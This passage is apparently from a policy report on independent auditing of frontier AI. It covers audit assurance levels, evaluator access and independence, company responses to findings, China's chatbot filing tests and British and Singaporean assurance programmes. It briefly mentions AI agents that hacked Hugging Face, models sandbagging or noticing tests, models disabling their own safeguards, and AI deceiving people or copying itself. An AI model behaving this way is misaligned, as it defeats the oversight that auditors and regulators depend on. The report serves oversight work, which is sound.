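|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
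| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; safety documents; samples of logs; staff interviews | Carelessness; favourable results picked out for publication | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
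| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain. Model M, which refused 83% of the 500 requests in its test, is the clearest example of the difference between the levels.

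At AAL-1, the auditors would run their own tests on M for a few weeks. They might report finding no evidence that M can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But they would rely heavily on the developer's statements and would not normally confirm that customers use the version they tested. The developer might also have an internal version of M with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, which the auditors would never examine. An accurate finding about one product can therefore mislead people about the company as a whole, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness".

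At AAL-2, the auditors would repeat a sample of the developer's own tests to see whether they also got 83%. They could find out whether the developer had run five safety tests and published only the best result. They would compare statistical patterns in answers from M and from the version on sale to confirm that the two were the same model. They would also interview staff to learn whether the developer followed its written policies. They might conclude that the developer had run its tests as described and followed its own release procedure, but they would be assuming that it was not actively deceiving them.

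At AAL-3, several auditors would work with the company for years and could examine anything. By accounting for the company's computing power, they could conclude that it had not secretly done a training run above an agreed size. Someone other than the developer would have to fund the audit, and an oversight body would receive the full reports. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a very sceptical party still would not rely on such an audit when the stakes were extremely high.

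AAL-4 applies when auditors must assume that the company has large resources and is trying to cheat. Several separately chosen teams would inspect data centres and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power or theft. The idea comes from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that such audits might one day verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

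They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they published the scale in January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year if developers and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that with large investments AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

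A company could satisfy the accord's third layer with an audit at any of these levels. If the company had to state the level, a foreign regulator could at least tell a three-week test from an investigation lasting several months.

But the level shows only how closely the auditors looked. AAL-2 auditors could conclude with moderate confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. The scale also has no pass mark, so two AAL-2 auditors could examine the same evidence about M and disagree on whether 83% is good enough.

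### What access shows

Brundage and colleagues sort the information a company can share into four domains: model, system, governance and operations. Auditors should also use public information. The table applies some of their examples to M.

| Access | What an evaluator could learn about M |
|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading the answers ("black-box" access) | How often M refuses the 500 requests and reworded versions of them |
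| M's written reasoning and the scores it gives to possible next words | Whether M writes that it may be in a test, and how close it came to a different answer |
| A version without safeguards | How much help a criminal could get if the safeguards failed |
| M's weights and internal activity ("white-box" access) | Whether a little retraining removes the refusals, and whether M shows signs of underperforming on purpose |
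| Incident reports, meeting notes and staff interviews | Whether managers overruled the people who ran the tests |
| Records of computing use | Whether the developer may have trained models it has not disclosed |

Deeper access creates risks for the developer. Someone who copied M's weights could run the model without any of its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or on its monitored devices. They also point to the "clean rooms" used in mergers, where a separate team can read a rival's secrets without taking part in decisions that they might influence. A newer option is to run the test inside protected hardware, so that the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the questions. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, a non-profit, but only on small systems that were not in commercial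 use.

The auditor's questions need protection too, because a developer could train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's questions and the model's answers without permission. They also propose that auditors plant marked items in their tests to help detect later whether a developer has trained on them.

If a developer says something is too sensitive to share but gives no adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. They want disagreements between the two sides to go to arbitration.

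After several companies had promised to let evaluators into their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure that the results would be useful. The institutes' joint exercises justify that concern. In the pilot, every team could have downloaded Llama 3.1 405B and studied its weights, so more access to the model would not have prevented the difference between the Singaporean and American maths scores, which came from the testing software.

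An evaluator can also have extensive access and still miss important evidence. If a company chooses 1,000 internal documents for the evaluator to read, it can leave out the one in which an engineer warned that M's filter fails in Spanish. For the highest assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors pick logs at random, compare a company's public and private documents, and offer employees a protected way to report what is missing. These measures would also be useful in less demanding audits, though they take time and need the company's cooperation.

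Lack of access is still a serious limit. No number of prompts sent to M from outside would reveal a secret training run or show that a manager had overruled the safety team. Access therefore determines which claims an evaluator can check, but checking them still requires a sound method.

### Evaluators inside the company

Developers increasingly provide deep access by placing evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators have access similar to employees' to a developer's systems, staff and documents, typically while working in its offices. METR, a non-profit evaluator, carried out the first in March 2026. Embedded evaluators have also investigated the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. An outside test of a finished product would probably have missed those agents, because OpenAI was running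 them internally.

In September 2026, leaders of several frontier AI companies called for embedded evaluators as a first step towards controlling the pace of AI development. The AI Evaluator Forum responded with an open letter on 18 September, 11 days before the accord. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions.

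The first is independence. A frontier AI company may not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. The evaluator must keep full editorial control over its work and disclose its conflicts of interest.

Second, a company should admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. The institutes' pilot exercise supports this condition, because comparing evaluations exposed errors.

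The third condition is transparency about methods, findings, access and the terms of the work. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence. The company may redact material for a limited time to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Intellectual property is such a broad category that a company could use it to remove much of what outsiders need to judge a test. The letter does not say how long the redaction process may last, whereas the EU's Code normally limits publication delays to 30 business days.

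The letter also asks for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that will continue even if the evaluator embarrasses the company. The last condition is that evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, though customers' data would remain off limits.

The accord covers little of this. It requires the outside auditor to be independent and to report to a committee of the board, which partly meets the Forum's condition on direct contact. Mascellino does not mention any requirement to publish the reports or any protection for an auditor who finds serious faults.

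The Forum wants conditions like these to become a formal, enforceable standard. It points to AEF-1, a set of standard terms for evaluations that METR and SecureBio have begun to adopt. Under AEF-1, evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and should choose their own methods rather than merely confirm results from the company's methods. Standard terms would also make it harder for a company to find an evaluator that accepts weaker ones.

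Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluators try to prove or disprove the developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. If M's developer claimed that M could not disable its own safeguards, the evaluators would try to make it do so. This gives evaluators something definite to check and readers a conclusion they can understand. But if a developer made only modest claims, they would be easier to confirm.

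Apollo warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The Forum likewise treats embedding as an addition to, not a replacement for, public transparency and wider access for researchers.

Working inside a company can also weaken an evaluator's independence. People who share an office with the safety team for a year may come to see its problems as the team does, and some may hope for a job there. Cooling-off periods between jobs would help, but Brundage and colleagues accept that long ones could be impractical in a field with few experts. In that case, recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical tasks for the auditor but not lead the audit.

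### Who pays and who benefits

Evaluators usually depend on information from the companies they examine. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that frontier companies therefore largely control what evaluators assess, who conducts and pays for the tests, what becomes public and how the results are interpreted.

A rule against paying for favourable findings addresses only part of this problem. An auditor that gets the same fee for any verdict may still hope that the client will hire it again next year. Brundage and colleagues say other industries have had recurring problems when companies choose their own auditors, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. The Forum's conditions do not forbid developers from paying their evaluators, and Illinois will let developers choose and pay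 their auditors.

Another safeguard is to limit how much an auditor earns from any one client. Some professions treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Frontier AI has so few developers that these limits would be hard to meet. If a firm audited only the accord's six signatories and charged each the same, it would earn about 17% of its fees from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay under 15%, and at least ten to stay within 10%. A firm could meet the limits by auditing smaller AI companies or working in other industries. It could not safely earn the extra fees by advising the same developers, because it might then have to judge its own advice.

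Share ownership raises a similar difficulty, since many people with the right knowledge used to work for developers and still own stock in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members own some if they disclosed it. A stricter rule would make the team more independent, but possibly too small or inexperienced to find the faults.

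Many of the people who propose rules for auditing would also benefit from more auditing. Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. In her article, she discloses this role and calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality reviews and, "where appropriate", accreditation. These rules would make Schellman's services more valuable and could exclude technical evaluators that have never sought accreditation.

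A firm that designed a developer's controls clearly has a reason to approve them, so Desai's commercial interest does not make her argument wrong. She also warns against making the process so expensive that smaller developers can't take part, although their participation would also give assurance firms more customers.

Technical evaluators have interests of their own. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, a commercial testing company. Another co-author, Rajiv Dattani, co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and signed the Forum's letter. AIUC has joined with the AICPA, an American accountants' organisation, to offer a combined service. Desai says it pairs SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants report on a company's data controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

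The accountants and the technical evaluators could each favour a definition of "qualified auditor" that suits their own skills. This is a good reason for someone who doesn't sell audits to set the final requirements. Under the accord, however, the companies develop the standards at their regular meetings, and they will also hire the auditors.

### Whether companies act on the findings

An independent, well-qualified evaluator improves safety only if someone acts on its findings. The most direct evidence comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three colleagues. They collected 449 reports on frontier models, published by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings.

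The researchers classified 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access.

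This figure measures public responses, which may be fewer than the changes companies actually made. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. If M's developer improved its filter after reading an evaluator's report but announced only "better safeguards", the change would not count. The study also drew on published reports, which may leave out faults that evaluators raised privately before release and developers then fixed.

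If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, their real response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. A regulator who reads that an evaluator found a serious fault in M usually can't learn whether M still has it.

Governments did not often act on the findings either. The researchers documented some influence on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. They also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could lead AI companies to respond more consistently. Casper also has a stake in the debate, as a co-author of the Brundage paper and a signatory of the Forum's letter.

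The accord could help inside companies, because it calls for the internal team and the board committee to make sure problems get fixed. If the companies keep those reports private, a repeat of the Belfer study would still find few public responses. Requiring companies to publish a short reply to each serious finding would make their conduct much easier to judge. They could delay the reply until they had fixed any fault that an attacker might exploit.

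Even a legal duty to audit may change little if it is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. The group worries that a poor system of outside assessment would also overlook the main causes of risk and the harms that affect people most.

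The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, so an auditor could assess every control it lists without checking whether M gives nurses bad advice or helps a landlord discriminate. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors look at errors that harm users, theft of models and data, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. This would address more of the Center's concerns but make each audit longer and more expensive, and few evaluators have expertise in all these areas.

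## China's registration tests for generative AI services

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China normally has to give regulators its test results. Since 2024, a national standard has required at least 90% of the model's answers to be acceptable. Neither the White House accord nor the laws in Europe and the three American states set a score that a model must reach before release.

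### Who must file

The rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the mainland public. Companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase is vague, but *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that it generally covers all public-facing generative products and may cover some products meant only for businesses.

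A company with its own model files with the national office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), while an application that calls a filed model registers with a local office. A separate algorithm registry, in use since 2022, is largely a formality. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,739 generative tools in that registry in April 2025. This figure is easily confused with the much smaller number of filed services.

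Officials can warn a company that breaks the rules, order it to make corrections and, in serious cases, suspend its service. They can also have foreign services blocked. Foreign companies can file too. Apple's AI service had completed filing for tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The Interim Measures have no provision for accepting tests done abroad.

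### Questions and pass marks

The numbers come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Most of its figures first appeared in TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document by TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity.

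Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as harming their health or invading their privacy
- two kinds of poor answer, inaccurate and unhelpful, in sensitive services such as medical information

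The company builds three banks of questions, updates them at least once a month, and draws random samples from them.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 checked by software | At least 90% acceptable answers in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
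| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third bank stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every question. The standard also requires people to check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images, and at least 96% of those items must be acceptable.

The 90% rule applies to the model's raw output, so the result doesn't reflect any filter in the finished service.

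"GB/T" marks a recommended standard rather than a mandatory one. The 90% pass mark for answers is in the main text, but the question banks, the sample sizes and the pass marks for refusals are in an annex "for reference". *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, nevertheless describes the standard as a requirement for providers. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, noted that a 2024 draft was not legally binding but might become binding in practice. The standard's recommended status makes little difference to companies that need the regulator's approval before they can launch.

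### What 900 acceptable answers show

Suppose 88% of a model's answers to questions of this kind are acceptable, and the questions are independent. In a sample of 1,000, an average of 880 answers will be acceptable, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 10. The model needs 900 to pass, and under the binomial distribution its chance of passing is 2.7%. A model with a true rate of 91% should pass but will fail 12.4% of the time. Errors are more common in the refusal checks because the samples are smaller.

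| Pass mark | True rate that should fail | Chance of passing | True rate that should pass | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% acceptable (1,000 questions) | 88% | 2.7% | 91% | 12.4% |
| At least 95% refused (300 questions) | 93% | 10% | 96% | 15% |
| At most 5% refused (300 questions) | 7% | 10% | 4% | 15% |

A model needs a true rate of about 92% to pass the first check 99% of the time. It has to pass two checks, one by people and one by software. If the two samples were independent and the software judged as well as people, a model with a true rate of 91% would fail at least one check 23% of the time.

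A model's answers to real questions are not independent. A model that mishandles one question about a banned protest will probably mishandle the next. In an extreme case, the 1,000 questions might form 100 groups of ten, with the model getting all ten questions in a group right or all ten wrong. The test would then be no more precise than one with 100 questions. The 88% model would pass about a third of the time, and the 91% model would fail 29% of the time.

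The calculation also assumes a single attempt, but a company that tests its own model can draw a new sample after a failure. With ten fresh samples, the 88% model would have a 24% chance of passing at least once.

A pass on a single, honestly run test is good evidence that a model's true rate on such questions isn't far below 90%. But the average can hide a serious weakness, as with model M's 83%. The bank must include a minimum of only 20 questions on harm to people's health, so a sample of 1,000 might contain about ten of them. A model that failed all ten would lose one percentage point. The minimum for terrorism is 50 questions, and a model that failed all of those in the sample would lose about 2.5 points.

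Readers also cannot compare two companies' scores, because each company writes its own questions and its own rules for judging the answers. The required minimums for the 31 risks add up to only 1,130 questions, and the company chooses the subjects of the other 870. It may also train the model on a bank of risky questions, and the standard does not require the final test to use different ones.

Bit Wise adds that the tests do not require red-teaming. A model that refuses a direct question about the Tiananmen Square protests could pass, but still answer when a user claims to be researching foreign misinformation. The standard does require other defences against such users, including monitoring what they type.

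### From self-test to approval

Under the 2024 document, a company could test its own model or hire an outside agency, though industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody hired one. For an in-house assessment, the company's legal representative and the people responsible for safety and legal matters had to sign the report. A company that missed a requirement could explain why and describe its plan to meet it, and the report would then conclude that the company had partly met the requirements.

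The authorities then run their own tests. Chinese lawyers interviewed between April and June 2024 told Bit Wise that companies gave accounts to the provincial CAC office so it could test the model before launch. Some said the CAC had outsourced this work to other agencies. A company whose model did poorly could retrain it and try again, sometimes several times. The CAC has not published its questions or pass marks. The lawyers also said that procedures were poorly formalised and kept changing, so current practice may differ.

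Companies often prepare for more than the written minimum. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, recommended 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%, because provincial offices often wanted higher scores than the standard required. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article that put the requirement at 20,000 to 70,000 questions. Stu Woo later described in the same newspaper a 2,000-question ideological test and specialised agencies that help companies pass it.

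Scholars disagree about whether this process amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety, which made the process more like licensing. For public chatbots, the lawyers' accounts of repeated testing support Sheehan. *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom* also describes local offices forwarding applications to the national CAC for final approval.

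The number of filed services has grown quickly. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 services had completed filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had registered with local offices, according to the latest figures in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October, 133 services completed filing, including three that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction.

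An operator must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number. The notice contains no test scores, and the CAC does not publish failed applications. A foreign regulator who looks up a filed chatbot therefore learns that Chinese officials accepted it, but not whether it scored 90% or 99%, which questions it got wrong, or how many attempts it needed.

Regulators use enforcement as well as filing. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the CAC took action against more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign.

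### Political content and safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the standard's list of risks covers political control as well as protection from harm. The first item is incitement to overthrow the socialist system, which appears under the same heading as terrorism, violence and false information.

The tests give political content more attention than most other subjects. The bank of questions to refuse and the list of at least 10,000 banned keywords only have to cover the first two groups, political or illegal content and discrimination. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that roughly half of the questions to be refused were about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which compares governments' and companies' lists of AI risks, links China's choices to official concern about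 public opinion and social stability.

A chatbot can't avoid politics altogether, however, because the questions it should answer include some on China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a press report that the CAC had limited how many test questions a model could decline. The company must therefore train the model to answer some political questions acceptably and refuse others.

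Critics see this as censorship. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) includes Chinese benchmarks in that criticism, among them a set of 400,000 Chinese prompts from an institute under the industry ministry. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, in which switching languages did not get around the censorship. It reports that when asked about a case in which hundreds of children were poisoned by lead in contaminated food, DeepSeek gave vague reassurance about the government's response and no details of who was responsible.

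The lead-poisoning case shows how the two aims can conflict. A worried parent needs facts about the poisoning, but an answer without them could pass a test for harmful political content. The standard has a category for unhelpful answers, but it applies mainly to sensitive services such as medical information. Readers cannot tell from a single score whether a company made its model less dangerous or more obedient.

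### The case for fixed pass marks

Chinese officials present the scheme as a way to set a minimum level of safety without holding back the industry. The Interim Measures give development and security equal weight. In August 2024, the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' compliance costs. Beijing officials have since said that filing now takes two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). They attributed the shorter time to one-on-one guidance for companies, and by February 2026 the city had 216 filed models.

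The growth in filings supports the claim that companies can operate under the rules. It is weaker evidence that the rules make models safer, because nobody outside the process can see how many models failed or what companies changed.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points to a different advantage of the numerical thresholds, which is that they suggest regulators are willing to impose safety standards based on what models can do. But the 90% rule measures whether answers are acceptable, not whether the model has a dangerous ability.

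Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud, which must follow the 2025 standard, were among the organisations that drafted it. Their involvement probably made the tests more practical, but they also had a reason to keep the pass marks achievable. Alibaba has argued publicly for looser controls on training data and more emphasis on outputs. CSET, the American research centre that translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

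### Frontier risks and international testing

The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to the risk that AI might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological and chemical weapons. It included no test for any of these, and the 2025 standard dropped the passage. A company can therefore meet the 2025 standard without testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

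Chinese researchers do study such risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of AI models in seven areas, which used "yellow lines" as warnings and "red lines" for more serious danger. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory cautioned that one-off tests cannot measure the effect of a model's help over a long period. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results do not show how dangerous current models are.

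Later work includes *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for frontier risks led by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) addresses models that anyone can download. Its authors come from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the developer Z.AI. Open models are particularly difficult for a scheme based on services, because a user abroad can run a Chinese model without the filters and monitoring that the filed service needs.

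China's AI rules may soon expand. *Boiling the Frog* reported in May 2026 that China was preparing a mandatory standard for AI agents, and Merits & Tree reported in July that the government was speeding up work on a general AI law.

China takes little official part in joint testing. It is not one of the International Network's ten members, and no Chinese institute is listed as a participant in the Network's three exercises. It has been more active in writing standards, including in the ISO/IEC committee on AI. In July 2026, governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which could give China another forum for work on testing.

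## National plans for AI assurance in Britain and Singapore

The British and Singaporean governments are trying to build a market of capable firms that companies can choose to hire to check their AI. Neither country has a general licence like China's, under which regulators decide whether a chatbot may reach the public. Britain focused first on the people who do the checking, while Singapore started by developing the tests.

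### Why Britain began with the profession

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government estimated that AI assurance had added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and employed about 12,500 people. But outside assessors made up a fairly small part of that market, and customers could not easily tell good assessors from bad ones. The government cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Assessors also had trouble getting information from clients, who worried about trade secrets or did not know what assessors needed.

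The government considered three ways to raise quality:

- certify or register the individuals who do the work
- award a quality mark to particular processes, such as a bias audit
- accredit assurance firms

The roadmap starts with individuals. It does not include the certification of AI products, so it would not lead to an official mark on a hospital's chatbot or on model M.

The government objected to certifying auditing processes mainly because experts have not settled on the right ones. Certifying a method might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and firms would find it harder to change the method later. Certification can also be slow and expensive. The government pointed to the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval takes six months to a year on average. It also argued that auditing firms' services vary too much for one set of accreditation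 requirements, and that there were few standards to accredit the firms against.

One good reason to certify people first is that a qualified person can switch to a better test more easily than a firm can rewrite a certified procedure. But to judge whether someone can test an AI agent competently, an examiner needs some idea of what a competent test looks like, and the joint exercises by government institutes showed that this is still unsettled.

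Training for AI auditors is also limited. The Alan Turing Institute, which studied AI auditors for the government, found that firms mostly trained their own staff because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use. It found that auditors need to judge both a system's technical compliance and its wider effects on society. The government therefore thought it was too early to set up a regulated profession. It proposed starting with a voluntary code and a list of skills. Certification or registration would follow, perhaps for auditors first because auditing is relatively mature.

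### Britain's progress

| Promised in September 2025 | Position in late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A consortium to develop the profession | Launched in June 2026 for an initial year |
| A voluntary code of ethics | In progress |
| A framework of skills and competencies | In progress |
| A map of the information assessors need | In progress |
| An £11 million innovation fund, open from spring 2026 | Measurement centre announced in January; fund only now opening for applications |
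| Professional certification or registration | To follow the code and the skills framework |

Most of this comes from techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a conference held by the technology industry's trade association. The consortium did not start until nine months after the government published the roadmap, so its first products are due in mid-2027. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists these products, which include a process for registering practitioners and advice on how British qualifications could fit with foreign ones.

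The consortium's membership may influence what it recommends. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the founding members. BCS, a professional body for IT, leads the group and had already called for AI assurance professionals to register. Other members include BSI, which sells certification, and UKAS, which accredits certifiers. All three know how to run registration, certification or accreditation schemes, but would also benefit from a system that relied on them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, and two independent experts provide some balance.

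In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. According to NPL, the centre will research ways to measure AI systems and help companies develop and try out assurance tools. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) reports that the government invested £10.5 million in the centre, while ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes it as part of the £11 million fund. It is unclear how much of the centre's money came from the fund. If all of it did, only about £500,000 would be left for other projects. The government spent roughly that much on an earlier competition, which paid four teams to develop ways of auditing AI for bias.

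Forecasts of the market's growth also vary. The government's figure of £18.8 billion by 2035 implies nearly nineteenfold growth, but a techUK director spoke of sixfold growth over a decade in the announcement of the consortium. Both forecasts depend on removing the barriers the roadmap describes. The roadmap now appears on the government's website under "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", and the succeeding government does not appear to have said whether it will keep the plan.

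### UKAS and the management-system standards

Accreditation has moved faster than the profession, although the government gave it a smaller role. UKAS has concentrated on ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages AI. It checks the bodies that certify companies to the standard, partly by watching their auditors at work with clients.

In September 2025 seven certification bodies were close to UKAS accreditation and 12 more were applying. UKAS was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. BSI became the first to be accredited, on 17 November (BSI, 2025). ISOQAR followed by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has also been accredited. BSI has since added an American accreditation to its British and Dutch ones, so three national bodies have now assessed it for the same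 standard (BSI, 2026).

Two further standards apply to the certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general requirements, such as competence and impartiality, for anyone who certifies management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for those who certify against 42001. India's accreditation body, NABCB, has begun to use it. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a checklist on which a certifier describes its documents and NABCB's assessors record their findings, with the requirements of 42006 added in red.

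UKAS has also started to accredit certification of individuals. In August 2026, PECB, a training and certification company, gained accreditation to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026). This partly fills the gap the government had found in certifying individuals' competence, but people who test models still have no equivalent.

### A good certificate and a bad score

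None of these bodies has to test a model. UKAS describes 42001 as a framework for governing AI responsibly, "ensuring that systems are safe", but a certificate is not enough to establish that a system is safe.

Suppose M's developer has a written procedure that requires staff to run the 500-request refusal test on each new version, send the score to a risk committee, and record the committee's decision and any repairs. A new version refuses only 200 of the requests, or 40%. The committee accepts the risk because it believes most customers add their own filters, and it gives an engineer six months to improve the score.

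An auditor then examines the developer's management of AI and finds from the records that staff ran the test, the right people saw the result, and someone is responsible for the repair and has a deadline. The developer can receive or keep its certificate even though M complied with 300 requests for help with crimes, because the developer followed its own management system.

The auditor would have grounds to object if the developer had broken its own rules, for example by releasing M despite a policy that required a score of 95%. The auditor might also challenge a risk assessment that ignored an obvious danger. But because developers set their own limits, a company with strict limits can find it harder to comply than one with loose limits, as under California's law.

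The certificate does give the foreign regulator some information. The 40% score is probably on file, and someone is responsible for improving it. A company without such a system might never have run the test. But a regulator who wants to know whether M is safe for hospitals should also ask for the score, the protocol and the committee's reasons.

In its press release *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, BSI warns of a "wild west" in which firms rush to sell AI audits without anyone checking them. The warning is fair, although BSI has a commercial interest in accredited certificates. Accreditation to certify against ISO/IEC 42001 reduces the danger, but only for audits of management systems.

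### Singapore's tools

In Singapore, AI assurance is mainly the responsibility of the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The foundation offers tools that companies can use themselves and helps them find outside testers.

The oldest of the tools, AI Verify, is a framework and software kit that companies use to assess AI systems against 11 governance principles. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that these principles correspond to NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, among others. Only some of the principles involve technical tests. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Verify Testing Ecosystem*, a guide from a private vendor, the software can measure how far a system's accuracy falls when its inputs change, but the checks for safety and security cover only the company's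 processes. A company could therefore complete the safety section much as it would prepare for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

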